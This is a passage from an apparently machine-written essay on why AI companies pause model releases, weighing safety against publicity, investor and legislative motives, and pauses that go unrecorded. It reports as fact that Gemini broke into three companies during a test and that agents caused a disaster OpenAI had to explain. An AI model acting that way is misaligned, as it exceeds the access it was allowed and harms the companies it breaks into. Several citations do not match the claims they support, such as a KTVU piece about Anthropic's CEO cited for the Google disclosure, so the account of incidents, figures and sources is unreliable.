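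A committee can also get its way without overruling anybody. If executives know that it would block a release, they may withdraw the model first and call the decision their own. Or they may already have been as cautious as the committee wanted. Outsiders can't tell either case from one in which the committee learned of the pause only when the company announced it. The minutes of the committee's meetings might show which happened, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI might make some of them public.

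The known pauses all look like company decisions. There is no public sign that anyone acted alone in these cases, as the head of safety might on Friday night, though staff at OpenAI may have done so and kept quiet.

### Whether a pause serves the company

Someone who distrusts the companies could explain most of these pauses without mentioning safety. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is. A voluntary pause may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to look responsible to investors as they prepared to sell shares. The day before its executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A company may also call a delay a safety measure when its model would have been late anyway.

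Anthropic's 15.9% share price rise seems to support this reading, but one day's trading is weak evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise would be worth roughly $200 billion. The shares had been volatile since the listing, however, and had fallen below their offer price the week before. Unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have attracted investors.

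The companies reply that the pauses were expensive. OpenAI lost weeks of training on its best models, gave up a release and must now pay for permanent monitoring. Anthropic describes its delays as costly and has moved many of the people who build its models to other work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom. Anthropic may have lost the most from its caution in 2022, when it held back the first version of Claude for about six months. After the company had become a success, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this delay had "real commercial consequences", because Anthropic could arguably have released a chatbot before ChatGPT.

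The pauses were probably not only for show, since a company could have got good publicity for less than it cost to stop its largest training run. But a company can want both publicity and safety, and a pause that reassures investors can still prevent a disaster. If pauses turn out to be good for business, that would give us a reason to expect more of them and weaken the argument that competition makes them impractical. A company that the market rewarded for pausing, however, can't easily claim that the pause was a great sacrifice.

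Some critics think the motives hardly matter because the pauses were too small. The longest lasted only weeks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, told Axios that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

### Decisions that leave no record

Companies announce most of their pauses, but they seldom disclose that they considered pausing and decided to continue. Suppose a company receives 100 serious warnings in a year, pauses after 10 and continues after 90. If outsiders learn of all 10 pauses but only two of the decisions to continue, the company will appear to have paused after 10 of 12 warnings.

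The decision of 27 June became public because it came before a disaster that OpenAI had to explain. If the agents had done nothing worse that summer, probably nobody outside the company would have heard about it. After an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The table above is therefore very little evidence of how often companies stop when they should.

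These cases provide even less evidence about choices that nobody can reverse. Each company that paused kept its weights and could start again, which may be why executives were willing to pause. They might be much more hesitant to delete a model, or much more reckless if they thought they had only one chance. No frontier developer is publicly known to have destroyed a frontier system because it was dangerous.

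The closest case is an open release by OpenAI. In July 2025, the company postponed publishing a model's weights for a second time to run more safety tests. Altman said the company wanted to be sure it had got everything right because it could not take the model back once it was out, the Russian news site Rambler reported. OpenAI tested what people could do by training the model further for harmful purposes, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and published the weights in August. The delay was sensible because it kept open the choice not to release, but the model was much weaker than those of 2026, so a mistake would have mattered less.
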